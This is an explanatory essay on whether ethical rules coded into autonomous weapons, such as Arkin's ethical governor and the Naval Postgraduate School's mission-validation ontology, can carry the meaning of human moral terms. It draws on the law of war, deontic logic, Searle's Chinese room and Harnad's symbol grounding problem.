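# Whether the ethical rules of autonomous weapons can mean what human moral rules mean

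## The question and the terms it uses

Autonomous weapons find and attack targets without further human help once someone has switched them on. Since the late 2000s, some engineers have proposed making these weapons lawful and humane by writing ethical rules into their software, which would check each attack against the laws of war before the weapon fired. The proposal depends on words such as "civilian", "surrender" and "excessive" having the same meaning in the program as they have for people. Philosophers have argued for decades over whether a computer's symbols can mean anything at all, and lives may depend on the answer when the computer controls a weapon.

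Take one rule: do not attack a person who is hors de combat. The French phrase means "out of the fight", and it covers anyone who has surrendered, fallen into enemy hands, or become too badly wounded or sick to defend himself. A soldier who has learned the rule can do a good deal with it. She can see that the man slumped against the wall with a shattered leg is out of the fight, and that he would be back in it if he reached for a grenade. She can explain to a recruit why armies have such a rule, and if she shot the man anyway she would know what she had done. In a weapon's software the rule might look like this:

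```
if status(target) == HORS_DE_COMBAT:
    fire_permitted = False
```

Elsewhere in the program, a routine has to work out `status(target)` from camera images, infrared readings and data from any other sensors the weapon carries. Whether the two lines are the soldier's rule depends on what `HORS_DE_COMBAT` means in the program. The programmer's choice of a familiar name makes them look like that rule when read as English, but it does not determine what the term means there.

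### Autonomous weapons and the law they would have to follow

The U.S. Department of Defense, in *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), counts a weapon system as autonomous if, once activated, it can choose targets and attack them "without further intervention by an operator". The definition includes such systems even when an operator supervises them and can override them. Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that the directive drops the word "human" from the 2012 version's "human operator". The change makes little difference, since the glossary defines an operator as a person.

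The same glossary distinguishes these weapons from semi-autonomous ones, which engage only the individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. A specific group could be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not every tank of a given model. So a weapon is autonomous if a commander gives it only a general description and leaves it to find the targets that fit. What it attacks then depends heavily on how its software applies the description. Some descriptions are easy to apply. Israel's Harpy drone has been able to detect and destroy radar emitters since the early 1990s, which arguably makes it autonomous under the American definition, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. A receiver can establish that something is emitting radar, but no instrument can directly detect whether a person is a combatant.

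The American wording is one of several in use, and it may change. Just Security reported in July 2026 that the White House had given the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive. In September 2026 a United Nations group of governmental experts agreed on a characterisation close to the American one.

Three rules of war matter most for what follows. The first is distinction, which allows an attacker to aim only at combatants and military objects. Civilians are protected except while they take a direct part in the fighting. A farmer who fires on a patrol is a lawful target while he is firing. He looks the same as he did before, so his status depends on what he is doing and whether it counts as taking a direct part in the fighting.

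Proportionality forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the anticipated military advantage, even when the target is lawful. A commander may bomb an ammunition depot knowing that a night watchman could die there, but he may not flatten a crowded apartment block to kill one sentry on its roof. The law sets no numerical ratio for the cases in between. Compliance depends on what the commander could reasonably expect when he decided, so a bad outcome does not by itself show that he broke the rule.

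Article 41 of the first Additional Protocol of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions is the main modern statement of the protection of people who are hors de combat. It covers a person whom the attacker recognises, or in the circumstances should recognise, as out of the fight, and it lapses if that person commits a hostile act or tries to escape. The words "should recognise" hold the attacker to a standard of perception and good sense, so the rule assumes an attacker who has both.

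American policy places these duties on people. The U.S. Department of Defense requires those who authorise, direct or operate such weapons to follow the law of war, and it requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Its directive does not require anyone to put ethical rules into the weapon. The idea of explicit ethical code came from elsewhere. The term means ethical or legal rules that are stated in a machine's software and used to make its decisions.

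### Machines with ethics written in

The question came out of machine ethics, a field that took shape in the mid-2000s. In *Machine Ethics*, Anderson and Anderson (2007) argued that the field was needed partly because machines were already doing things with ethical ramifications and would do more of them. Their examples included a South Korean plan to put a robot in every home. In the same years, Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, applied the idea to war. He proposed an ethical governor, a software module that checks an intended use of force against encoded rules and can block it, and he argued that robots might come to behave better in battle than soldiers do.

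Armed forces have since moved closer to needing an answer. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine, which now forecasts that future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems", according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story published by NDTV. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The doctrine also calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on decisions that use AI, but does not supply any. Whether an ethical guideline can be unambiguous to a machine is close to the question this report examines.

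The usual classification of ethical agents comes from the philosopher James Moor's *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*. An ethical-impact agent is any machine whose actions have ethical consequences, whether or not anyone intended them. An implicit ethical agent has no ethics in its software, but its designers have built it to behave safely. An explicit ethical agent uses ethical knowledge or reasoning to make decisions. A full ethical agent makes ethical judgements of its own and can justify them. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) gives an assembly-line robot that puts a worker out of a job as an example of an ethical-impact agent, and an aircraft's autopilot as an example of an implicit one. Humans are the only accepted examples of full ethical agents, partly because they have consciousness, free will and intentionality (the capacity of thoughts to be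 about something).

Weapons fit these categories. A landmine has an ethical impact. A missile whose warhead disarms itself outside a set area is implicitly ethical. It spares a hospital outside that area, though the word "hospital" appears nowhere in its program. The two lines of code about `HORS_DE_COMBAT` would make a weapon an explicit ethical agent, as would any explicit ethical code. The soldier is a full ethical agent.

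Tolmeijer and colleagues object that Moor never says what a moral agent is, and they turn to a definition by the philosopher Kenneth Himma. On his account, a moral agent can make free choices, can deliberate about what it ought to do, and is capable of "understanding and applying moral rules correctly in the paradigm cases". The last condition requires both understanding and correct application, but a machine might apply a rule correctly in the standard cases without understanding anything. Their survey, which collected 48 machines from 49 papers, did not depend on whether the machines understood moral rules. A machine qualified if it was explicitly sensitive to ethical variables and had ethical behaviour as its main focus.

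The roboticist Alan Winfield sees a "huge gulf" between explicit and full ethical agents, because full ethical agents would almost certainly need something approaching human intelligence. If intelligence were all that was missing, more capable software would eventually close the gap. Moor instead distinguishes acting in accordance with ethical principles from acting from them, on the basis of an ethical understanding, and he looks forward to robots that do both. A very intelligent program might still only act in accordance with its rules, and explaining what more there could be requires some distinctions from the philosophy of language.

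### Symbols, extensions and concepts

If a programmer replaced `HORS_DE_COMBAT` with `Q17` throughout the weapon's program, the weapon would behave exactly as before. The processor compares strings of bits and branches on the result, so it makes no difference what a string looks like to an English reader. This is what philosophers mean when they say a computer works on syntax, the shapes of symbols and the rules for manipulating them. Semantics concerns what the symbols mean or are about, which is called their semantic content. A soldier who received a radio order to spare all Q17s would have to find out what a Q17 was before she could obey.

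The renaming shows that the semantic content of `HORS_DE_COMBAT`, if it has any, must come from something other than its resemblance to a phrase in a treaty. It might come from the programmers' intentions, or from a reliable link between the symbol and wounded people. The renaming doesn't show that the symbol means nothing, because human words don't get their meaning from their spelling either. English speakers could replace the word "surrender" with another sound, and people would go on surrendering as they do now.

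If the weapon's term does have content, it can be compared with the soldier's term by extension or by concept. A term's extension is the set of things it applies to. The concept it expresses is the way of thinking of those things, and different concepts can share an extension. Suppose that one night the patients in a field hospital are exactly the men who arrived in the third truck. A guard ordered to protect "the patients" and a guard ordered to protect "the men from the third truck" will protect the same people. But only "patients" helps explain why nobody may shoot them. The two descriptions could also have applied to different people. If an unhurt driver had climbed down from the truck and stayed, he would have been one of the men from the truck but not a patient.

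Training data can produce this kind of accidental agreement. Suppose engineers want a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, to recognise soldiers incapacitated by wounds. They train it on film from exercises in which every actor playing a casualty lies still and every actor playing an able-bodied soldier moves about. The classifier may learn a term that amounts to "lies still", which agrees with "incapacitated by wounds" on every training example and so earns a perfect score. In combat, a weapon using this classifier would spare a sniper lying motionless under a net and fire on a man writhing on the ground with two broken legs. The two terms differed in meaning from the start, but the film contained no example that could reveal the difference.

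Many different rules can fit the same examples, which leaves room for such accidents. If each target is described by ten yes-or-no features, there are 2^10, or 1,024, possible descriptions. If a thousand of them are labelled correctly, 24 remain unlabelled. A rule may label each of those 24 either way, so 2^24 rules, nearly 16.8 million, fit all thousand examples but differ from one another on the rest. Engineers narrow the choice by favouring simple rules and selecting features carefully, and this often works well. But "lies still" is a simpler rule than "incapacitated by wounds", so favouring simplicity can lead to the wrong rule.

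The practical force of a moral judgement is its bearing on what the person who makes it is moved, or has reason, to do. It is separate from both extension and concept. A soldier has a man in her sights, sees that he is unconscious and bleeding, and lowers her rifle for that reason. In the program, the label stops the shot because a programmer wrote a line that connects the two. If the programmer changed `False` to `True` in that line, the same label, computed in the same way from the same pixels, would permit the shot. An army that wanted to kill the wounded could use the classifier unchanged to find them.

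A defender of the machine can fairly reply that the soldier's restraint also has causes, such as drill and upbringing, and that a person with a different history might have fired. So the whole difference cannot be that someone installed the connection. A better candidate is that the soldier can treat the man's condition as a reason. She can weigh it against an order to shoot, refuse the order because of it, and answer for the refusal afterwards. Whether any machine could do this is debatable, but the two lines of code plainly do not.

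### Three claims

Someone who says that a weapon's rule means the same as a soldier's could be making any of three claims. *Same extension* means that the weapon's term applies to all and only the people to whom the human term applies. *Same concept* means that the two terms express the same way of thinking about those people. *Same practical force* means that applying the term affects what the weapon does in the same way that the corresponding judgement affects what a person does.

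Two terms can apply to exactly the same cases without expressing the same concept. Suppose a weapon's sensor reads pulse and body heat from a distance, and its designers find a pattern that matches, in every case that ever arises, the people whose wounds have put them out of the fight. The weapon would spare everyone whom that part of the rule protects. Its term would still be about pulse and heat, while the soldier's is about a person who can no longer fight and whom there is no longer any need to fight. The difference doesn't matter to the wounded man, but it matters to the commander, who has only a record of past cases and must decide whether to trust it in a new valley against an enemy with new habits. If the weapon's term expressed the same concept as hers, she would have some reason to expect agreement there. If the match is only a correlation between wounds and body heat, she needs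 a separate reason to think the correlation will hold.

The concept also determines what counts as a mistake. A soldier who fires through dust at a man with a white flag has made a mistake by her own standard, and she will say so when the dust clears. The classifier that had learned "lies still" followed its learned rule when it picked out the writhing man, so its choice was an error only by a standard that people have to supply. The U.S. Department of Defense likewise defines an "unintended engagement" as force against persons or objects that commanders or operators did not intend as targets.

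Two agents can have the same concept without it having the same practical force for both, and the clearest cases are human. An officer who orders his men to shoot their prisoners must know what a prisoner is to give the order, but he does not treat their captivity as a reason to let them live. A machine could be in a similar position without malice if it had the soldier's concept of a wounded man but used it only to compile casualty figures for historians.

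Concept and practical force are harder to separate for a word like "wrong". Some philosophers hold that a person who calls an act wrong but feels no motivation at all to avoid it has not made a moral judgement, only repeated a word that other people use. If they are right, a machine for which "wrong" lacked this practical force would lack the concept too. Others think that an officer can know that what he is doing is wrong and simply not care.

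## How ethical rules are written into a weapon's software

The best-known design for putting ethical rules into a weapon is the ethical governor, built by Ronald Arkin's group. Arkin set out the wider design in a 2007 report, whose abstract appeared in MountainRunner's *Implementation of ethical controls on robots* (2007). The design was meant to keep a robot's lethal actions "within the bounds prescribed by the Laws of War and Rules of Engagement". Rules of engagement are orders that tell forces when they may, or must, use force in a particular operation. By 2009 the group was running a prototype of the governor in simulation.

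### The governor, step by step

Arkin's governor is named after the device that James Watt put on steam engines to keep their speed within limits. It sits between the software that chooses actions and the hardware that carries them out. It checks each proposal to fire and either passes it on or cancels it, but does not look for targets itself.

The weapon's perception system assigns the target a class, such as combatant or noncombatant, and a number for how certain the classification is. Before the mission, someone sets the certainty required for each class. A module called the evidence generator combines these results with map data and mission parameters and turns them into short statements, such as that the target is inside the permitted area or near a medical facility. The rules operate only on these statements, not on images.

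Each rule is a record in a database. Rules from the law of war stay there permanently, while most of those from the rules of engagement last for one mission. Here is a rule from the prototype, slightly shortened:

| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| Type | Prohibition |
| Origin | Laws of war |
| Active | Yes |
| Brief description | Cultural proximity prohibition |
| Full description | Nobody may attack cultural property, including buildings dedicated to religion, art or science |
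| Logical form | `TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark` |

"Discriminated" means that the system has classified the target with enough certainty. The origin and the two descriptions are for human readers, and the governor does not use them directly. If someone replaced the full description with unrelated text, the governor would still cancel the same attacks.

The full description and the logical form state different rules. The description protects buildings, while the logical form protects any target near one. The logical form would forbid an attack on a tank parked beside a museum, even if the attack would leave the museum untouched and so would not break the rule in the description. The engineers sensibly chose the more cautious condition. They needed a proxy, a measurable feature that stands in for the property the rule names, because a program can compare a target's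 position with a list of landmarks but cannot look up whether an attack is an attack on cultural property. Someone also has to decide what distance counts as near and which landmarks to list.

The governor then evaluates the rules in a fixed order, which in outline is:

```
if target not classified with enough certainty:  do not fire
else if any prohibition is true:                 do not fire; report and replan
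else if no obligation is true:                   do not fire; continue mission
else:                                            look for an acceptable way to fire
```

An obligation here is a rule that requires force, such as "Enemy convoys must be engaged". A governor with no active obligations would never allow a shot. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, argue that this makes responsibility clearer, because somebody must have stated in advance what the weapon must attack. This requirement makes the governor stricter than the law of war, which allows an attack on a lawful target whether or not anyone has ordered it.

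The published algorithm has a line for people who are hors de combat. After a prohibition has blocked a shot, the program checks whether a previously identified target has surrendered or is wounded. If so, it changes his status to noncombatant and notifies friendly forces to take him prisoner. The algorithm leaves recognizing a surrender to the perception system, just as the two lines of code about `HORS_DE_COMBAT` left `status(target)` to another routine.

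If a proposal satisfies the prohibitions and obligations, the governor selects a weapon and a release position. It starts with the most effective weapon on board and considers each position from which that weapon would destroy the target, discarding any that would break a prohibition. For each remaining position, it estimates the total structural damage and casualties, labeled "carnage" in the algorithm, and keeps the position with the lowest total. If that total is too high, the governor repeats the search with a less effective weapon. If no weapon has an acceptable position, it cancels the attack.

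A small lookup table sets the limit on collateral damage. It rates the military necessity of a target from 1 to 5 and sorts the expected collateral damage into none, low, medium and high. Level 1 allows none, level 2 allows low, levels 3 and 4 allow medium, and level 5 allows high. Arkin's group called these values purely hypothetical, so it would be unfair to treat them as a proposal for how many civilian deaths a target justifies. But the algorithm needs some table of this kind, so it assumes that "excessive" can be a number or a category.

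### Two simulated attacks

The group tested the governor in MissionLab, a program for specifying and simulating robot missions. A simulated unmanned aircraft carrying four Hellfire missiles and two GBU-12 bombs flew a set route, looking for enemy troops and vehicles inside two areas where it was allowed to attack. The experimenters set the aircraft's control software to attack every enemy it identified, so that the governor would have attacks to block.

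In the first scenario, the aircraft finds enemy soldiers attending a funeral in a cemetery, and the control software proposes an attack. The evidence generator produces statements that the target is inside the permitted area, has been discriminated, is a gathering of troops and is near a cultural landmark. These statements meet the conditions of the cultural proximity prohibition, so the governor cancels the attack and reports which rule blocked it. In a similar real case, reported by the Associated Press in September 2006, the American military declined to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral.

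In the second, harder scenario, an enemy convoy has stopped with a hospital to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a parked taxi to the south. The experimenters rated the necessity of attacking it at 2, so only low collateral damage is acceptable. The governor rejects a release position from which the bomb would damage the hospital, then keeps searching until it finds one that leaves both buildings standing. It permits the attack, which may kill the people in the taxi.

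That result depended heavily on figures that people had entered, and the weapon data were also hypothetical. The GBU-12 bomb had a 90 per cent effectiveness against a small convoy and endangered noncombatants within 2,000 feet, while the figures for the Hellfire missile were 20 per cent and 20 feet. Because the algorithm begins with the most effective weapon and stops at the first one whose harm is acceptable, it would not have tested whether a Hellfire could have spared the taxi. A commander might defend the bomb by arguing that a missile would probably have failed, but that argument played no part in the program's calculation. Its designers describe the calculation as following the Principle of Double Intention, proposed by the philosopher Michael Walzer, which requires a soldier to try to reduce civilian harm and to make sacrifices in doing so. Their code applies a narrower rule, which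 selects the least harmful position for the first acceptable weapon.

The demonstrations show that the prototype applied its rules correctly to the statements it received, but they do not test whether a real aircraft could produce those statements. Given that the men are enemy soldiers and the cemetery is a cultural landmark, a person could work out the first result by hand. The design treats accurate target identification as a major assumption, which Arkin expects technology to meet eventually.

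### What the operator accepts

A second component, the responsibility advisor, deals with the people who send the weapon out. The operator logs in, and the system checks that he is authorised and when he last trained. He chooses a mission, then reads each of its obligations in plain text and accepts them one at a time, along with any prohibitions that have changed since his training. Finally, he types his name to take responsibility for the mission. Arkin and colleagues add that responsibility also falls on whoever writes the machine's rules of engagement and whoever translates them into a form it can use.

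The operator accepts each rule as a sentence, but the weapon runs the rule's logical form. If the operator had approved the rule about cultural property, he would have agreed to protect buildings, while the weapon would be avoiding points on a map. This difference may seldom lead to different actions in practice, but the operator's signature does not ensure that the two forms match, so a great deal depends on the translator.

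The advisor also handles overrides. An operator can reverse the governor's decision in either direction, and the final permission is the exclusive-or of the two settings:

```
may_fire = governor_permits XOR operator_overrides
```

An override can therefore permit an attack the system has forbidden or stop one it has permitted. Arkin and colleagues would let one operator stop an attack at once. Forcing a forbidden attack would require coded authorisation from two people, and the system would report the override to legal counsel and international authorities. They think it might be wiser to leave out the power to force an attack.

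The group's test of the advisor was small, with an experimenter playing a naive user. One of the two scenarios re-enacted video footage in which an Apache helicopter fires on three men with an improvised bomb, killing two and wounding the third. The pilot is then instructed to kill the wounded man. The advisor correctly displayed the obligations towards prisoners that would apply on a similar mission. The group tested whether the advisor showed the right text to a human reader, and the advisor did not have to recognise that the wounded man was out of the fight. The group described the work as only a proof of concept.

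### One rule in deontic logic

The prototype's logical forms use propositional logic, which joins whole statements with "and", "or" and "not". The design also allows for deontic logic, the logic of what is forbidden, permitted and obligatory. In that notation the soldier's rule about people who are out of the fight looks like this:

```
∀x ( HorsDeCombat(x) → F Attack(x) )
```

The rule reads: for every x, if x is hors de combat, then it is forbidden to attack x. The parts of this rule have very different roles in the logic.

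| Symbol | Reading | What the logic supplies |
|---|---|---|
| `∀x` | for every x | its full definition |
| `→` | if ... then | its full definition |
| `F` | it is forbidden that | its links to "permitted" and "obligatory" |
| `HorsDeCombat(x)` | x is out of the fight | nothing |
| `Attack(x)` | the weapon attacks x | nothing |

According to the links in the third row, an act is forbidden if it is obligatory not to do it, and permitted if it is not forbidden. Given the statement `HorsDeCombat(target7)`, a program can therefore infer that attacking target 7 is forbidden, and so not permitted. It could make the same inference if the statement were written `Q17(target7)`. Deontic logic guarantees that the conclusion follows from the premises, but it provides no way to check that target 7 is a wounded man and not a rock.

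Even `F` means less than the English word "forbidden" may suggest. A dining club could use the same symbol to ban brown shoes, and draw the same kinds of inference from it. The logic determines which conclusions follow from a prohibition, but the people who write it down have to judge whether it is a moral one and whether anyone has reason to obey it.

The governor also uses the moral word "obligation" in a technical sense, which is not quite its sense in deontic logic. In standard deontic logic, no act can be both obligatory and forbidden. But when the group ran the cemetery case through the responsibility advisor, it showed the user both an obligation to fire on the targets and a prohibition on firing at targets near cultural property. The governor avoids the clash by checking prohibitions first and stopping if one applies. Its obligations are conditions for firing. At least one must hold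 before the weapon fires, and prohibitions can cancel them. This is a sensible way to build a safety device.

### Mission orders checked against a vocabulary

A group at the Naval Postgraduate School in California moved the checking to before the mission. *Doctrine and Ethics Compliant Autonomy Using An Ontological Framework* (Brutzman, Blais and colleagues, 2022) starts from the premise that robots cannot reliably follow orders in ordinary language. The group therefore writes missions in a structured language that officers can read and software can process. Moral responsibility stays with people because, in the group's view, only humans can take it on.

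A mission in this system is a flow chart of goals, such as searching an area and then collecting a sample for an underwater vehicle. Each goal can succeed, fail permanently, or run into a constraint. Constraints have their own branch in the chart because a vehicle that must stop for an ethical reason often ought to act differently from one whose engine has failed. For instance, it might consult a human commander before using lethal force.

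The group then translates the flow chart into an ontology, a formal vocabulary of kinds of things and the relations that can hold between them. It has classes for missions, goals, constraints and vehicles. The relation `canExecute` links a vehicle to the goals it can carry out, and `canIdentify` links a vehicle to a constraint if it can recognise when that constraint is about to be violated. Automated reasoning software can then test a mission against the ontology's rules. According to Brutzman and colleagues, the software can show that the chosen vehicles can carry out the goals, that at least some ways of running the mission might achieve them, and that no way of running it breaks a constraint.

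The group calls this semantic validation. The Naval Postgraduate School's *Ethical Control of Autonomous Systems and Robots* states that the goal is orders that are "semantically coherent, precise, unambiguous, and without internal contradictions". "Semantic" is used here in the sense of formal logic, where an interpretation assigns a set of objects to each class name and a set of pairs to each relation. Statements are consistent if at least one interpretation, whatever it is, makes them all true together, so the test does not pick out the one the commander had in mind.

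Suppose an order includes the constraint "do not attack hospital ships", and the planners have recorded that the vehicle `canIdentify` that constraint. The order passes validation even if the vehicle's camera cannot tell a hospital ship from a freighter at dusk, because the reasoning software works from the record and has no access to the camera. Validation can still catch some mistakes before launch, such as giving the job to a vehicle with no recorded ability to recognise the constraint. Such mistakes are easy to make in a long order for several vehicles.

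Brutzman and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out the conditions that indicate an approaching violation. They assume that the robot can interpret its surroundings well enough to notice one. They also report a problem with the ontology language, which treats a missing fact as unknown rather than false. If a rule requires every mission to have a vehicle and the planner forgets to list one, the system may infer that an unnamed vehicle exists instead of reporting an error. Arkin's governor has the opposite weakness. If nobody has put a small mosque on the map, the governor receives no statement about a landmark, and the prohibition does not block the shot.

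The Naval Postgraduate School also has the larger, long-term objective of showing that no technological limits prevent people from applying to robots the same kind of ethical constraints that already apply to human beings. Validating mission orders cannot show that by itself, because a constraint on a human sailor relies on her ability to recognise a hospital ship, and the model assumes that ability.

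### Matthias's objections and Arkin's aims

The fullest criticism of the governor as a moral device came from Andreas Matthias, a philosopher who had worked for more than a decade as a software developer. In *Algorithmic moral control of war robots* (2011), he compares it to Watt's governor for steam engines. The owner of a steam engine has no motive to defeat its governor, because he wants the engine to run at a safe speed, but an army that designs and operates a robot has a motive to weaken a device that stops it from attacking some targets. Matthias thinks this conflict of interest makes effective control impossible. Sharkey (2017) reports in *Can we program or train robots to be good?* that he would call the device an ethical advisor, because the military can adjust or override it when it considers the necessity high enough.

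The two-person rule for overrides addresses part of this problem, but it does not cover the necessity rating, which the military also sets. A commander who wanted the convoy destroyed whatever the harm to its surroundings could rate the target at 5. The collateral-damage table would then allow more damage, and he would not need an override. The prohibition on damaging the hospital would still hold, but the apartment building has no such rule in the demonstration and was protected by the table instead.

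Matthias also objects that the governor treats morality as the correction of deviations from a reference action, much as a thermostat corrects a room's temperature, and so leaves out conscience and dissent. Arkin and colleagues insist that a robot has a right, and even a responsibility, to refuse an unethical order. By this they mean an order that breaks its stored rules, which the governor can refuse. Matthias instead points, in an interview with Reisener and Lehr (2012), *Wir müssten schon über ein alternatives Universum reden*, to people who saved lives by disobeying orders under the Third Reich. A governor loaded with that regime's rules would have allowed those orders.

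His third complaint is that the design fails to distinguish between laws, rules of just war, rules of engagement and moral rules. Military officials write rules of engagement in secret for a particular conflict, and no public body approves them. He told Reisener and Lehr that morality is supposed to let people decide impartially, and that impartial rules would sometimes favour the enemy. He is right that rules of engagement are not morality. The rule "Enemy convoys must be engaged" stops applying when the operation ends, and a pilot who fails to comply because of engine trouble has done nothing wrong. A rule of engagement can have a moral purpose, as many limits on force do, but its authority comes from a command.

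The argument that these rules contradict one another is less convincing. Matthias cites rules for Kosovo that Arkin used as an example. One protects civilians and civilian objects, and another makes enemy aircraft over enemy territory legitimate targets, which Matthias reads as covering civilian airliners. A military lawyer would presumably read the second rule as subject to the first, and a governor that checks prohibitions first would reach the same result if it could identify an airliner. Another Kosovo rule, which Sharkey takes from Arkin's work, is harder for a program to apply. It allowed minimum force against someone unlawfully "about to commit an act which endangers life" if there was no other way to prevent it. Applying it requires judging a stranger's intentions and the soldier's other options.

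Arkin's reply rests mostly on the modesty of his claim. In 2007 he wrote that he did not expect robots to be perfectly ethical in battle, only more ethical than human soldiers. His reasons, as Sharkey lists them, include that a robot need not protect itself, that its designers could leave out emotions that cloud judgement, and that it would not distort what it observes to fit its expectations. None of these reasons requires the robot to have a conscience. If the aim is fewer unlawful killings, most of Matthias's points about moral agency do not undermine Arkin's case, but his point about who controls the settings does. Matthias accepted that under very different conditions, including public code and independent builders, someone might build a machine that behaved better in war than a person, but he did not believe those conditions held.

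Matthias later co-wrote *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis and colleagues, 2017), which states the difficulty in terms closer to engineering. It argues that designers who start from ethical principles can implement a general term, if at all, only in a reduced form with one clear interpretation. According to the paper, this has advantages, because people can settle the interpretation before deployment and check the system against it. This works best where designers can predict the situations the system will meet. The cultural proximity rule is such a reduction, but situations on a battlefield are hard to predict.

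### Later work on the two designs

Arkin's more recent work separates law from ethics more carefully. Arkin, Wagner and colleagues wrote *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems* after May 2024 with staff from Lockheed Martin and funding from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The paper proposes a score for an autonomous weapon's readiness. A number records legal compliance, with 0 for an illegal use and 1 for the minimum that a military lawyer would accept. Optional letters record ethical capabilities beyond what the law requires, such as deliberate efforts to reduce civilian harm. One of the paper's examples is a child soldier who attacks. It may be lawful to shoot him, but a soldier may still have reason to look for another way.

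The project evaluates weapons rather than installing a governor in them. Its software breaks the claim that a weapon acts ethically into smaller claims until it reaches ones that observations in simulation can support, and it runs many variants of each mission. The worked example reuses the earlier convoy scenario, with the convoy parked between the hospital, the apartment building and the taxi. Arkin has also described a version of the governor for health care, which his group calls an "intervening" governor.

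Brutzman and colleagues developed their ideas through years of robot-control experiments, including sea trials with two underwater vehicles, Phoenix and Aries. The project's page, in a copy from July 2025, lists four standard missions of increasing difficulty for testing the ethical controls and demonstrates them with simulation replays.

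## What could give a machine's symbol a moral meaning

Arkin's governor and the Naval Postgraduate School's validated orders both start from statements that another part of the system must supply, which might include `NONCOMBATANT(target7)`. People use "noncombatant" for someone nobody may aim at, such as a farmer, a child or an army medic. Whether the weapon's symbol is about such people depends on what gives symbols their meaning, and philosophers have several rival theories about this.

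Two versions of the symbol show how the theories differ. In the hand-coded version, a programmer's routine assigns `NONCOMBATANT` to every person on whom the sensors detect neither a weapon nor a uniform. In the other, a trained classifier assigns the symbol. To build it, engineers collected thousands of pictures of people, and human annotators labeled each person as a combatant or a noncombatant. The engineers then adjusted a neural network, a program of many simple units joined by connections of varying strength, until its outputs matched the labels. Nobody gave the network a definition of a noncombatant. In both weapons, a line of code forbids firing at anyone assigned the symbol.

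Both versions already have derived meaning, which a symbol has only because people use it in a certain way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* gives the examples of the sign "%" and the red octagon used as a stop sign. Similarly, two officers planning an attack over lunch can let a salt cellar stand for the hospital. Thoughts seem to be different, because people could think about how to get through a junction safely before anyone had agreed on a sign for it. Those thoughts must have got their content in some other way, and most theories of content try to explain how. If a machine's symbol got its content in the same way, its meaning wouldn't depend on what people took it to mean.

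### The Chinese room

The best-known argument that no program can give a machine's symbols meaning comes from the American philosopher John Searle. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) was responding to claims about software, developed by Roger Schank's group at Yale, that could answer questions about short stories. If a story described a man storming out of a restaurant without paying for a burnt hamburger, such a program could reply that he had not eaten it.

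Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and an English rulebook that tells him which characters to hand out in response to which others. He identifies all the characters by shape. The rules are so good that people outside cannot tell his answers from a native speaker's, but he still understands no Chinese. A computer running the same program has nothing he lacks, so Searle concludes that running a program is never enough by itself for understanding.

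Searle's Chinese room argument can be applied to an autonomous weapon. Suppose Searle sits inside the weapon and receives cards covered in unfamiliar marks. He looks the marks up in a rulebook, which sometimes tells him to hand out a card that reads `NONCOMBATANT` in a script he doesn't know. The weapon then doesn't fire and a farmer survives, but Searle has no idea that there was a farmer or a weapon. He would say that a neural network classifier doesn't understand its labels either, because he could do the network's arithmetic by hand without learning anything about farmers. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) notes that his criticism covers neural networks as well as programs that manipulate symbols by rule.

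According to the systems reply, Searle is only one component, and the understanding belongs to the whole system of man, rulebook and paper. Searle answers that if he memorised the rulebook and worked outside the room, he would contain the whole system and still not understand Chinese. But memorising a system may not make him identical with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* reports Jack Copeland's argument that parts of our brains solve tensor equations so that we can catch cricket balls, though most of us couldn't solve one ourselves. Similarly, a part of Searle might understand Chinese even though he doesn't.

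Searle objects that the systems reply begs the question, since the only reason to believe that the whole system understands is that its answers are good. He is right that the reply gives no positive reason to believe it, but his Chinese room story doesn't rule it out. *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) draws a more modest lesson from Searle's argument, that somebody has to explain how a system can understand when its central symbol manipulator does not.

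The robot reply is more relevant to weapons. On this view, a computer shut in a room understands nothing, but giving it cameras, microphones and limbs could change that by causally linking its symbols to things in the world. A weapon already has a camera and a gun. Searle answered that some of the incoming cards could come from a camera and some of the outgoing ones could drive motors, and the man in the room would understand no more than before. The philosopher Jerry Fodor replied that this shows only that a man shuffling cards is the wrong kind of link, and that another kind might still give the symbols meaning.

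Searle's argument gives a good reason not to infer understanding from a program alone. He regarded brains as machines that think, and he thought it an empirical question whether a device made of other materials could have the same causal powers. But he didn't describe those powers precisely enough for an engineer to check for them, so his argument gives little guidance on what a machine would need besides a program.

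### Grounding in the senses

The psychologist Stevan Harnad accepted Searle's argument against pure symbol systems and tried to identify what they lack. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) compares such a system to someone who has to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary, where each entry leads only to more characters. The hand-coded symbol is in the same position, because its definition leads to more symbols, `WEAPON` and `UNIFORM`. An English-speaking programmer can interpret them all, but Harnad calls such an interpretation "parasitic" on the meanings in her head.

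On his account, adding a camera is not enough. He criticises the idea that a self-contained symbol module need only be "hooked up to peripheral devices" to detect the objects its symbols refer to, because picking out those objects is most of the problem. The ethical governor is a module of this kind. *Symbol Emergence in Robotics* (2015) makes the same point about robots in general, arguing that anyone who designs a symbol system from the top down and then installs it in an autonomous agent will run into the grounding problem.

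In Harnad's own proposal, a system needs internal copies of sensory patterns, which let it judge how alike two horses look. It also needs to filter those copies down to the features that reliably separate horses from mules, donkeys and anything else it might confuse with them. Harnad thought neural networks were a natural candidate for learning these features. Once the system has learned them, "horse" can name a category that it can pick out for itself. It can then combine such names into descriptions of the form "An X is a Y that is Z".

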